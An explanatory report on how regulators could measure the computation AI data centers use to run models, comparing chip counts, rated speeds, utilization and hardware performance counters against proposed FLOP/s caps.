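# Measuring the computation that AI data centers actually use to run models

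## What is to be measured, and for whom

AI data centers house specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. Several proposals for governing AI would cap the number of arithmetic operations per second that the chips behind an AI system may perform. To enforce such a cap, a regulator needs to know how much computing the chips actually did, but no single instrument in a data center measures this. A chip's data sheet lists the speed the chip could reach, the electricity meter measures energy, and the billing system records how much text customers sent and received. Converting any of these into operations per second requires assumptions, and an operator with a reason to understate the figure can choose assumptions that lower it.

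Even a chip maker may not know how fully its own machines are used. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes an efficiency review of large internal clusters at NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported how fully they used the chips. NVIDIA had no such measurement for the other 80% of chip-hours until the team built one from counters inside the chips.

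### Operations, chips and rated speed

An operation here means one addition or one multiplication that a chip carries out. AI models work mostly with floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

The chips that do this work are accelerators, most of them descended from graphics processors (GPUs) and built to multiply large tables of numbers. Pedersen and colleagues derive the rated speed of one common accelerator, NVIDIA's H100, from its design. It has 132 processor blocks, each able to do 4,096 operations per clock cycle, and the relevant circuits run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these figures gives about 989 trillion operations per second. Installed peak capacity is the rated speed of one chip times the number of chips.

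The figure of 989 trillion applies only to 16-bit number formats. A number format is the number of bits and the layout that the chip uses for each number. The same H100 can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and half as many with TF32, a longer format. A cap in FLOP/s that doesn't specify a format is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two or more. The nearest legal precedent is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should estimate the computation used to train a model. The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever the format. That determines how to count the operations a chip has performed, but its maximum rate still depends on the format.

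### Why chips run below their rating

Achieved throughput is the number of operations per second that the chips actually perform, averaged over a stated period. Utilization is achieved throughput divided by installed peak capacity. It is usually well under 100%, and for inference this is because of how language models produce text.

Training is the computing that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the computing that runs the finished model. A language model handles text in tokens, units of about a short word. When it receives a request, it first processes all the tokens in the prompt in parallel, a phase engineers call prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time in a phase called decode, in which the full model runs again for each new token.

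Reading a prompt and writing an answer load the chip differently. When the chip reads a prompt, it processes many tokens for every parameter it fetches from memory, so its arithmetic units stay busy. To write each token, it must fetch the parameters again and does only a little arithmetic with them, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting. Operators reduce this waiting by writing answers for many users at once. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares the shared fetch to a single warehouse trip that fills many orders. But the chip must also reread a separate record of each conversation so far, which other users' answers can't share, so that part of the work stays limited by memory however many users the operator groups together.

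*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. Arithmetic utilization divided by memory-bandwidth utilization equals the operations the work needs per byte fetched, divided by the operations per byte at which the chip's arithmetic and memory are in balance. In its example, an NVIDIA H20 chip writes 64 answers at once. The work needs about 11 operations per byte and the chip balances at 74, so even when correctly configured, the chip uses only 12% of its arithmetic capacity while using 80% of its memory bandwidth.

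Compute utilization on the same hardware can change several-fold with the mix of reading prompts and writing answers. *ConfluxServe* (2026) reports tests of a 14-billion-parameter model on an H100 in which normalized compute utilization was about 16% when the chip only wrote answers. Mixing in around 1,000 prompt tokens per step raised it to 75%, and around 2,200 raised it to 90%, but this lengthened the wait for each written token. The mix in a real service depends on its customers. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), requests through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, averaged about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens in late 2025. Models that reason at length before they answer shift the mix toward writing, and *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) finds that such workloads run almost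 entirely in the writing phase.

Heat and power reduce the chip's speed further. Pedersen and colleagues ran only large matrix multiplications on an H100, which is close to the ideal load, and its clock averaged 1.352 billion cycles per second, compared with the 1.83 billion assumed in its rating. At that clock speed, the chip could reach at most about 74% of its rated speed. Training jobs also fall short, averaging roughly 20% utilization in the NVIDIA review, where the company considers 35–50% healthy.

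Utilization is thus the least reliable term in any estimate that starts from the hardware. The European Commission's hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the rated speed and the utilization. In one of its worked examples, 370,000 H100 chip-hours at an assumed 50% utilization give 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 20% utilization that NVIDIA found in its own clusters, the same chip-hours would give 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

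### Aguirre's cap

The main example of a cap on inference comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that governments should prevent the building of highly autonomous, general AI that surpasses people, and that they should do this by limiting computing, because only a handful of companies make the chips. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output, and a second limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which an AI system computes its outputs. In 16-bit arithmetic, 10^20 FLOP/s is the combined rated speed of about 100,000 H100s.

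The sample rules in Aguirre's *Appendixes* add two lesser duties to the cap. Any tightly networked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s faces stricter verification, in which the hardware sends usage data to a remote "governor" and regularly needs its permission to keep computing. Custodians, the parties that hold the hardware, also report the total computation performed on it to a government agency. The cap applies to the rate of computation actually used, the stricter verification to the rate a cluster is capable of, and the custodian's report to the total computation performed.

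Aguirre wants a standards body to settle the details of counting, and offers definitions to start from. Behind each output he draws a "compute causal graph", the set of all computations that could have changed that output, including those that trained the model. The sum over this graph is the Output Compute. The Inference Compute Rate, the quantity that the cap limits, is then

(computation used to produce the next output) ÷ (time between the two outputs).

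Training sits behind every output alike, so it drops out of the rate.

The definition is clear for one model giving one stream of answers, but harder to apply to a commercial service. Suppose a model applies 100 billion parameters to each token. By the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, each token requires 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so a user who receives 50 tokens a second accounts for 10^13 FLOP/s. Ten million such users at once would bring the service to 10^20 FLOP/s. The service would then have just reached the cap if it counts as one system, but would be far below it if each conversation counts as its own series of outputs.

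Tracing the graph exactly would also take a lot of work. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie and colleagues (2025) sketch a scheme in which secure processors attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. They note that the scheme needs fairly detailed tracking to avoid counting the same work twice. An operator could also do part of the work elsewhere and bring in the results as ordinary data, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls FLOP "laundering".

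Aguirre writes that, for a model running at a steady rate, the Inference Compute Rate is approximately the total speed of the cluster that runs it. For the question about the ten million users, this means counting the whole cluster, which is also far easier for a verifier to check. But it measures capacity rather than use, at least if "speed" means rated speed, as it seems to when he equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that mostly generates answers at 16% utilization performs about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, and Aguirre's approximation would give about six times that.

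There is a case for counting unused capacity against the cap. If only use counted, an operator could install 600,000 H100s, stay under 10^20 while running inference, and exceed the cap several times over when the workload changed. A capacity limit would prevent this, but it would also penalise every operator whose chips wait on memory, including most of those running inference, and it would give the regulator no information about how the chips are used. Measuring actual use only makes sense if the regulator is willing to let operators own more capacity than they are allowed to use.

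The shortcut has the same problem with number formats. Aguirre's note equates the 10^18 tier with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. That tenfold difference seems to require 16-bit arithmetic on the older chip and 4-bit on the newer one. Chips of the newer generation are only about two and a half times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, going by the peak speeds in Pedersen and colleagues.

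Few other proposals limit speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Four give numerical thresholds, but only Aguirre's and one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues set a strict ceiling in FLOP/s. The Miotti proposal sets its ceiling at 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of Aguirre's, with licensing from 10^17. A third proposal starts monitoring at 16 H100s, which avoids the problem of measuring use because it counts chips instead.

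### Executed operations and model operations

Two ways of counting the operations behind the same answer can give different totals. One counts model operations, which are those the mathematics requires, by multiplying the model's parameters by tokens. The other counts executed operations, which are those the chips carried out, including padding and work whose results nobody uses.

Padding arises because a chip multiplies matrices in tiles of fixed size. When a matrix does not fill the last tile, the software fills the gap with zeros, which the chip also multiplies. Pedersen and colleagues found that for large matrices of convenient dimensions, this extra computation averaged 2–3% and never exceeded about 9%. For small matrices, it could exceed 50%.

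Discarded work is harder to bound. Many services use a small model to guess the next few tokens and a large one to check the guesses, then discard the wrong ones, which a token count can miss. Ansari (2026) considered including a method of accounting for such drafts in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, but dropped it, partly because none of the providers surveyed offered one. A token count can also overstate the computation if it ignores that providers store and reuse the results of prompts they have already processed.

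For one NVIDIA training job on 288 chips, the training software calculated 54.27% utilization from the model's design, while hardware counters measured 25.58%. The software's formula used the wrong dimensions for part of the model and overstated its operations about threefold. After engineers corrected the formula, the design-based figure fell to 18.45%, and the hardware figure was still almost 40% higher. A regulator with only the software's original report would have accepted the overstatement, and a formula error could just as easily produce an understatement.

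Whoever writes the rule has to specify which count applies, or each operator will pick the lower one. The European Commission lets developers estimate from the hardware or from the model's design, and says they need not include recomputation, which means calculating intermediate results a second time to save memory. Chips execute that work, so a developer who starts from hardware counters may subtract it or leave it in, and the two totals will differ. Precedents also differ on whether to count discarded work. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private training data and keeps ten, the Commission counts all 100, whereas Aguirre leaves out trial models that people reject.

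For a cap on inference, executed operations seem the better choice. A verifier can count them without knowing the model's design, and a mistaken formula cannot lower the count. This measure is somewhat unfair, because an operator with inefficient software reaches the cap sooner while providing the same service. Model operations correspond more closely to what users get, but counting them requires the operator to disclose the design or the verifier to take the formula on trust.

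### The averaging period

Throughput is an average, so whether a cluster exceeds a cap can depend on the averaging period. A cluster with an installed peak of 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s might run at 75% of that peak for one hour a day and at 10% for the rest. It would average 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s during the busy hour, three times Aguirre's cap, but about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s over a month, about half the cap.

The right averaging period depends on what the cap is for. Aguirre wants it partly to stop AI from "operating too quickly", and a monthly mean would let an operator save up a month's allowance for a few days of very fast work. A cap with that purpose needs a short averaging period, but reports can still be infrequent, since an operator could file once a quarter and state the highest hourly average. An instantaneous reading is of little use, because a chip's clock speed changes several times a second and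 the NVIDIA counter that Pedersen and colleagues rely on averages over windows of up to 30 seconds.

### Operator, verifier and customer

The operator, which Aguirre calls the custodian, runs the data center and is subject to the cap. The verifier is the regulator, inspector or auditor who checks the operator's figures. Customers send prompts or rent chips to run their own models. When the chips are rented, the operator may not know what they are computing. Because these parties' interests differ, a measurement method has to pass three tests.

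The first is accuracy, meaning how far the figure can be from the truth when everyone is honest. For training, the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. With the same margin on an inference cap of 10^20, actual use could exceed the cap even if the reported figure were 8 × 10^19.

Resistance to tampering matters when operators are dishonest. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer who declares 80% of a data center's computing as inference when the whole facility is running one training run. A cap on inference would create the opposite incentive, to declare inference as training. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms against different adversaries and finds that fifteen already rely on commercial technology, but that none is adequate when a capable state is running the model.

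Privacy depends on what the verifier learns about customers' text, the operator's model and the operator's business. Aguirre would limit oversight to usage data, with no access to models or their data, but still expects objections about surveillance. Ansari considers the problem more serious for inference than for training, because monitoring individual queries directly affects the people who wrote them. A verifier who could read and rerun every prompt would have an accurate figure that is hard to fake, but no customer would accept the arrangement.

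### The law as it stands

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States appears to require anyone to measure inference in operations per second. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Ansari finds that neither covers inference. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on advanced AI, but these deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

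When a developer uses one model to generate private training data for another, the European Commission includes that computation in the second model's training total. This is the only inference it counts, so running a model for customers adds nothing to the total.

Pending American bills would not change this much. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress. The most far-reaching, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal body limit the inputs developers may use to build frontier models. Those inputs presumably include computing power, but the provision covers building models, not serving them. A separate bill would require data center operators to disclose their energy and water use, with fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers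 to disclose power and water use*).

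## Counting chips and their rated speed

The simplest way to estimate a data center's computing is to count its chips. The verifier lists the operator's accelerators, confirms that they exist and match their description, and multiplies the number of each model by its rated speed in a stated number format. The total is the installed peak capacity. This method is cheap and unintrusive because it doesn't measure what the chips do, but for the same reason its result can be several times higher than actual use.

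### Making the list

A public registry is harder to falsify than a list supplied by the operator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which chip owners tell a central regulator what they own and where it is, and every sale requires a new entry. The paper rates the idea highly feasible within a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is a little more cautious and calls registries "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no new research. Ansari's version tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction. This is practical because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made advanced chips in 2023, so a regulator can get the starting list from manufacturers and check operators against it.

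The verifier also has to decide which chips count as one cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty that starts monitoring at 16 H100s, has the most detailed rule. It treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. This makes it harder for an operator to divide a large cluster into several small ones on paper. It is less clear how the rule would apply to copies of one model that run in different cities and never exchange data while answering users.

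A registry of chip owners doesn't always show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates how much computing the leading AI developers use, notes that cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The registry would therefore list those chips under names such as Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. To attribute them to a particular AI service, the verifier would also need the rental contracts.

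### Confirming the list

Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. A criminal case, still unproven, shows how an inspection could fail. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that three men helped send AI servers to China in breach of export controls, through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors. Before a later inspection by the U.S. Department of Commerce, one of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

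An operator under a cap would want to show fewer chips than it has, and could also use replicas to do this. The replicas would keep the count at the registered site correct while the real servers ran somewhere else. The operator might also pass off new chips as an older, slower model.

Serial numbers on stickers are weak evidence. A better check is to switch on a random sample of servers and have each chip sign a message with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. According to Ansari, the H100 already has such a key. If 5% of the servers at a large site are fakes, testing 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The delay before a chip replies also limits how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen reference servers to measure these delays would cost less than $1 million over several years.

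Sampling exposes false entries in the list, but the verifier has to compare the list with manufacturers' sales records and look for undeclared sites to find chips that are missing from it.

### From chips to operations per second

Multiplying a chip's number of processor blocks by the operations each block performs per cycle and by the chip's top clock speed gives 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) for the standard H100, called the SXM. For NVIDIA's newer GB200, Pedersen and colleagues multiply 148 blocks by 8,192 operations per cycle and 2.062 billion cycles per second to get about 2,500 TFLOP/s. Both results match NVIDIA's published figures for 16-bit arithmetic.

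The H100's matrix units have a lower top clock speed than the rest of the chip, so a verifier who used the general figure of 1.98 billion cycles per second would overstate the rating by 8%. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) used an H100 NVL, which also has 132 processor blocks but is rated at only 835 TFLOP/s. An inventory that lists only "H100" could therefore be off by 16%. NVIDIA also quotes 1,671 TFLOP/s for the NVL, but that figure applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern, which lets the chip skip them. A count of operations performed should use the lower, "dense" rating.

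The table shows how many chips it takes to reach the two rates in *Keep the Future Human*, 10^18 FLOP/s for stricter verification and 10^20 FLOP/s for the cap.

| Chip and number format | Rated speed (TFLOP/s) | Chips to reach 10^18 FLOP/s | Chips to reach 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, 16-bit | 989 | 1,010 | 101,000 |
| H100 SXM, 8-bit | 1,979 | 505 | 50,500 |
| H100 NVL, 16-bit | 835 | 1,200 | 120,000 |
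| GB200, 16-bit | 2,500 | 400 | 40,000 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 5,000 | 200 | 20,000 |
| GB200, 4-bit | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

Whether a site is over the cap can depend on the number format used to rate its chips. A site with 60,000 H100s has an installed peak of 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is well under the cap, and 1.19 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit, which is over it.

Counting in "H100-equivalents" doesn't remove the ambiguity, because Scher and colleagues define the unit by the 16-bit rating and Epoch AI by the 8-bit one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Their combined rated speed is 17 times Aguirre's cap in 16-bit arithmetic and 34 times in 8-bit. A verifier with a real inventory could count more precisely than Epoch AI, which had to work from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity and NVIDIA's sales mix and gives a 90%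 range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Scher and colleagues offer a second definition that avoids the doubling. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, a measure that US export controls also use. An H100 scores 15,824 at both 16-bit precision (989 × 16) and 8-bit precision (1,978 × 8). This measure works well for comparing chips, but a cap written in FLOP/s still requires a figure in FLOP/s.

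### When the figure is a ceiling

Installed peak capacity should be an upper limit on achieved throughput, but only if the inventory is complete and the verifier rates each chip in the fastest format it supports. An H100 listed at 989 TFLOP/s can exceed that figure when it runs a model in 8-bit arithmetic, if the work keeps its matrix units busy enough.

Even the fastest rating covers only the matrix units. An H100 also has general-purpose arithmetic units, which could add up to about 7% to its 16-bit rating. Leaving these out matters little in practice, because matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the operations in a typical language-model layer, according to a figure that Pedersen and colleagues cite.

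Below the ceiling, the count gives no information. A cluster that runs flat out and one that sits idle have the same installed peak.

### How far use falls below capacity

The evidence for training is fairly good. The NVIDIA review found average utilization of about 20%, and Pedersen and colleagues found an average of 25% across 608 training jobs on H100s. In the latter study, jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%, while jobs on 1,536 chips averaged 12%. These averages cover only chips assigned to a running job, so including spare chips would lower them.

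xAI has around 500,000 NVIDIA chips, and an internal memo put their utilization at about 11%, according to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A researcher at a rival company called this very low, but said most competitors found it hard to pass 40%. If all 500,000 chips were H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic, their installed peak would be almost five times Aguirre's cap, but the throughput they actually achieved at 11% utilization would be about half the cap.

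Published figures for inference are patchier and mostly record how busy the chips were, not how many operations they performed. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed public data from an Alibaba Cloud service that runs private models on demand. They report in *gKSM* that a single copy of a model used only around 20% of its chip's computing capacity at peak. *ROSE* (2026) replayed 24 hours of real requests to a small model on eight NVIDIA H800 chips and found that the processors were busy 18.9% of the time on average. A processor can count as busy while it waits for memory, so the share of arithmetic capacity in use was probably lower.

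Much of this slack is deliberate. Users expect quick answers, so operators install enough chips for the busiest moments. In the *ROSE* study, peak traffic was 1.7 times the daily average. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the slack at the Chinese company Tencent by running non-urgent jobs on about 8,050 production chips whenever these had no user requests to handle. The extra jobs occupied the chips for 34.6% of the time on average and did work that would otherwise have needed 2,170 more chips.

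It is unclear how well these results apply to the largest services. Three of the four come from Chinese clouds or small tests, and the fourth, the xAI memo, may mostly reflect training. The Information's article suggests that low utilization is less of a problem in inference, because developers can run finished models more predictably. But traffic in the Tencent clusters came in bursts, and smoothing it required special software.

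A regulator who multiplied installed capacity by a typical utilization, say 25%, would replace a reliable upper limit with an unreliable estimate. The result would be more than twice the actual use of a company at 11% utilization, and more than a third too low for a company at 40%.

### Tampering, privacy and fairness

An operator will find it hard to understate installed capacity if manufacturers and regulators track chips from the factory. AI servers are bulky and expensive, and their sale, shipping and maintenance leave records. The method uses no software readings that the operator could alter, and once the rule fixes the number format for rated speed, there is no formula to dispute. The count can still miss servers that left the tracked supply chain, and inspectors who trust labels can be misled.

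Counting chips also reveals little private information. The verifier learns the number, type and location of an operator's chips, but nothing about customers' text or the models. Operators may still object because a rival could learn a lot about a company's plans from its chip purchases, and because inspectors need physical access to sensitive buildings.

The main objection to limiting installed capacity is that it is unfair, because it counts idle, spare and research chips as if they were serving users. The distortion is large for a company that develops its own models. Epoch AI notes that most of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to research and training, so a chip count would classify as inference a fleet used mostly for other work. A limit would also penalise operators that keep spare chips for busy periods and reward those that let their users wait.

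### Do peak ratings still compare like with like?

Rated speed is becoming a poorer guide to what a fleet can deliver. Some newer chips, such as those from Groq and Cerebras, have far more memory on the chip itself, so their arithmetic units spend less time waiting for data. Operators also increasingly use one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate answers, which lets them tune each group to its task. Either change can raise the number of answers a fleet produces without altering its rated speed. For some unconventional designs, it is also unclear what should count as one operation.

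One reply is that a chip's maximum rate can still serve as a ceiling even if it is a poor estimate, because the chip can't exceed it however its memory is arranged or its work divided. This works for a ceiling, provided that the regulator defines an operation for each new design. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that operations per second matter more than other specifications, but as a precaution their treaty also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s.

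The reply is weaker if the regulator uses chip counts to set the cap as well as to check it. Suppose the regulator caps the number of chips assuming they will run at 20% utilization. If better designs later raise utilization to 60%, operators could do three times as much computing without adding a chip.

Chip counts are therefore most useful for deciding which operators to meter. If an operator's full inventory, rated in its fastest format, comes to less than 10^20 FLOP/s, the operator cannot exceed Aguirre's cap and needs no further metering. This would exempt anyone with fewer than about 50,000 H100s or 10,000 GB200s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each had access to more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the regulator would have to measure use directly for companies of that size.

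## Reading the chips' own performance counters

Accelerators already contain performance counters, which could measure their use directly. These small registers count hardware events, such as the clock cycles in which a particular circuit was busy. Engineers read them to learn why a program runs slowly. A verifier could use them to calculate how many operations a chip performed, without knowing which model it ran.

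On NVIDIA's data center chips, the driver passes the counts to a monitoring program called DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager). According to NVIDIA's *Feature Overview*, DCGM takes one reading per second by default and at most ten, and it slows the chip very little. DCGM reports dozens of figures, but the one operators quote most often is useless for enforcing a cap.

### Why "GPU utilization" misleads

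NVIDIA's standard tools display a percentage called "GPU utilization". The *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the share of a sampling period, at most one second long, in which at least one kernel was running. A kernel is a small program run on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. The percentage is the same whether the kernel occupies every processor block or only one, and whether the blocks are calculating or waiting for memory.

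*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) reports almost 3,000 runs training small language models on six types of chip. When the chips processed one text at a time, they achieved about 1% of their rated speed, but the NVIDIA chips showed 40–55% GPU utilization. An AMD MI210 showed 100% regardless of how many texts it processed at once, because AMD's software uses a counter that only records whether the chip is active or idle. For the runs with one text at a time, a verifier who multiplied these percentages by rated speed would overstate the computation at least fortyfold.

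DCGM also reports "SM activity", named after the streaming multiprocessor, NVIDIA's term for a processor block. This figure has a similar flaw, because NVIDIA counts a block as active while it waits for data from memory. Chips spend most of their time waiting for memory when they generate answers.

### Overall FLOP Utilization

The useful counter is the one for the matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores and which do nearly all the arithmetic in an AI model. In May 2026, Pedersen and colleagues published a measure based on it, called Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU):

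OFU = (share of cycles in which the matrix units are busy) × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The second factor is necessary because a chip's rated speed assumes its maximum clock speed.

Suppose the matrix units of an H100 are busy in 40% of cycles, and its clock averages 1,600 MHz against a maximum of 1,830 MHz. Its OFU is 0.40 × 1,600/1,830 = 0.35. Multiplying this by the chip's 16-bit rating of 989 TFLOP/s gives about 346 TFLOP/s.

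The maximum clock speed cancels out of this calculation because the rating is also calculated from it. A verifier can get the same result by multiplying the busy cycles per second (0.40 × 1.6 billion) by the operations per cycle (132 blocks × 4,096 operations). The maximum affects the result only if someone uses two different values for it. An operator who divided by the H100's higher general clock speed, 1,980 million cycles per second, but kept the 989 TFLOP/s rating would report 320 TFLOP/s, which is almost 8% too low.

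To calculate a chip's computation from the share of cycles its matrix units are busy, you also need its clock speed. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, a test program kept the matrix units of an older chip, the A100, busy for about 93% of cycles but achieved only 253 TFLOP/s, or 81% of the chip's rated 312 TFLOP/s. A reduced clock speed probably explains most of the difference between 93% and 81%.

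### The same reading in different number formats

The counter records that the matrix units were busy, but not which number format they were using. An OFU of 0.35 on an H100 therefore means 346 TFLOP/s if the chip was doing 16-bit arithmetic, about 692 if it was using 8-bit, and about 173 if it was using TF32.

This helps engineers compare jobs without knowing the formats, but it can be seriously misleading when a cap is set in operations per second. Pedersen and colleagues followed a large training run that normally used a mix of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. When the engineers switched to 16-bit alone to look for faults, the number of operations per second stayed roughly constant, but OFU rose because the same work kept the matrix units busy for longer. A verifier who watched only OFU would have wrongly concluded that the run was performing more operations per second.

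Separate counters for each format would solve the problem, but NVIDIA provides only some of them. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, the catalogue of everything DCGM can read, lists separate matrix-unit counters for 16-bit floating-point numbers, integers and double-precision numbers. It lists none for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers, the fastest formats. The *DCGM Metrics Reference* from the Kempner Institute, an AI research institute at Harvard, names an 8-bit counter that NVIDIA's catalogue lacks, to be shown "if available".

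A verifier might fill the gap by subtracting the counts for the named formats from the catalogue's counter for all matrix instructions. The remainder would be 8-bit and 4-bit work. This fails if the chip already counts that work under one of the other headings, and NVIDIA's catalogue doesn't say whether it does. The headings also describe circuits, which don't always correspond to formats. Pedersen and colleagues found that NVIDIA's mathematics library sometimes runs TF32 multiplications on the 16-bit circuits.

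NVIDIA's more detailed profiling tool, Nsight Compute, counts operations by format. But comprehensive profiling makes programs run two to ten times slower, according to *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for collecting counters from chips around the world. An inspector could use the tool for a few minutes on a sample of chips, but an operator could not run it continuously.

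If a chip mixes formats, the verifier has to average their ratings, and the right average depends on whether the operator has declared each format's share of busy cycles or its share of operations. A GB200 is rated at 2,500 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 5,000 in 8-bit. If it spends half its busy cycles on each format, its effective rating is 3,750. If half its operations are in each format, the 16-bit operations take up two thirds of the busy time and the effective rating is 3,333. An operator that didn't specify which share it meant could lower its figure by 11%.

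A verifier without reliable evidence about number formats can assume the chips used the fastest one and treat the resulting total as an upper bound. For 200,000 H100s at an OFU of 0.35, the total is 6.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.4 × 10^20 in 8-bit, so whether the operator exceeds Aguirre's cap depends on the format. At an OFU of 0.08, the totals are 1.6 × 10^19 and 3.2 × 10^19, both far below the cap, so the verifier doesn't need to determine the format.

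### How accurate the readings are

Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on matrix multiplications, where the dimensions of the matrices determine exactly how many operations are needed. Dividing the number of operations by the time taken gives the true rate. For each of seven combinations of chip and format, they ran 500 multiplications with randomly chosen dimensions, repeating each one for five minutes. The table gives the average error in percentage points of rated speed.

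| Chip and number format | Mean error of OFU | Mean error after correcting for padding |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GB200, 4-bit | 1.21 | 1.15 |

Padding caused nearly all the error on the H100. A cap on executed operations should count padding, so the right-hand column measures accuracy more fairly. On the GB200, a consistent underestimate of about one point remained, which the team thinks is probably a side effect of the experiment's very fast sampling.

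The second test used 608 real training jobs, which ran on between 8 and 5,888 H100s over two weeks in 2025. No one knew the true rate for these jobs, so the team compared OFU with the utilization that the training software had calculated from each model's design. The two averages nearly matched, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but the two measures agreed much less well on individual jobs. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the mean absolute error was 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the average reading. The software had miscounted the model's operations in 82 of the jobs, and excluding those jobs raised the correlation to 0.78.

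About one in six of the remaining jobs still differed by more than ten points. Agreement was best in the largest jobs, with an average gap of between 0.3 and 4.1 points at every size from 768 chips upward. For 48 jobs on 16 chips each, the average gap was 12.2 points, half the utilization that the software had reported. Pedersen and colleagues trace the largest discrepancies to the software's formulas but don't explain this gap. Since neither figure is known to be correct, the test can't show how much of the disagreement comes from OFU.

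The third test is the most relevant to the companies a cap would affect. It covered the run with mixed number formats, which was 711 hours of training on 6,144 GB200s. OFU and the software's figure agreed to within one percentage point on average. The correlation between them was 0.72 for individual readings and 0.98 for averages over each of the run's 174 jobs. Much of the disagreement was therefore short-lived noise that averages out, so an hourly total over thousands of chips should be more accurate than a single reading from a small job. Averaging would not remove an error that is always in the same direction, such as one caused by a wrong assumption about the number format.

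### Padding, clock readings and work outside the matrix units

Padding on large matrices is usually 2–3%, but Pedersen and colleagues found that it averaged about 5% and reached 12% when the dimensions were awkward. Padding also depends on the software. For TF32, NVIDIA's library selects older kernels that waste more, up to 33% on small matrices.

Counters also include the work of recomputing intermediate results. In a job that trained an image and video model on 256 GB200s, the software reported 26% utilization, while OFU was 34%. The software's formula had left out recomputation, and its figure rose to 33% once the team added it. A regulator that excluded recomputation, as the European Commission allows for training totals, would need a separate estimate of it.

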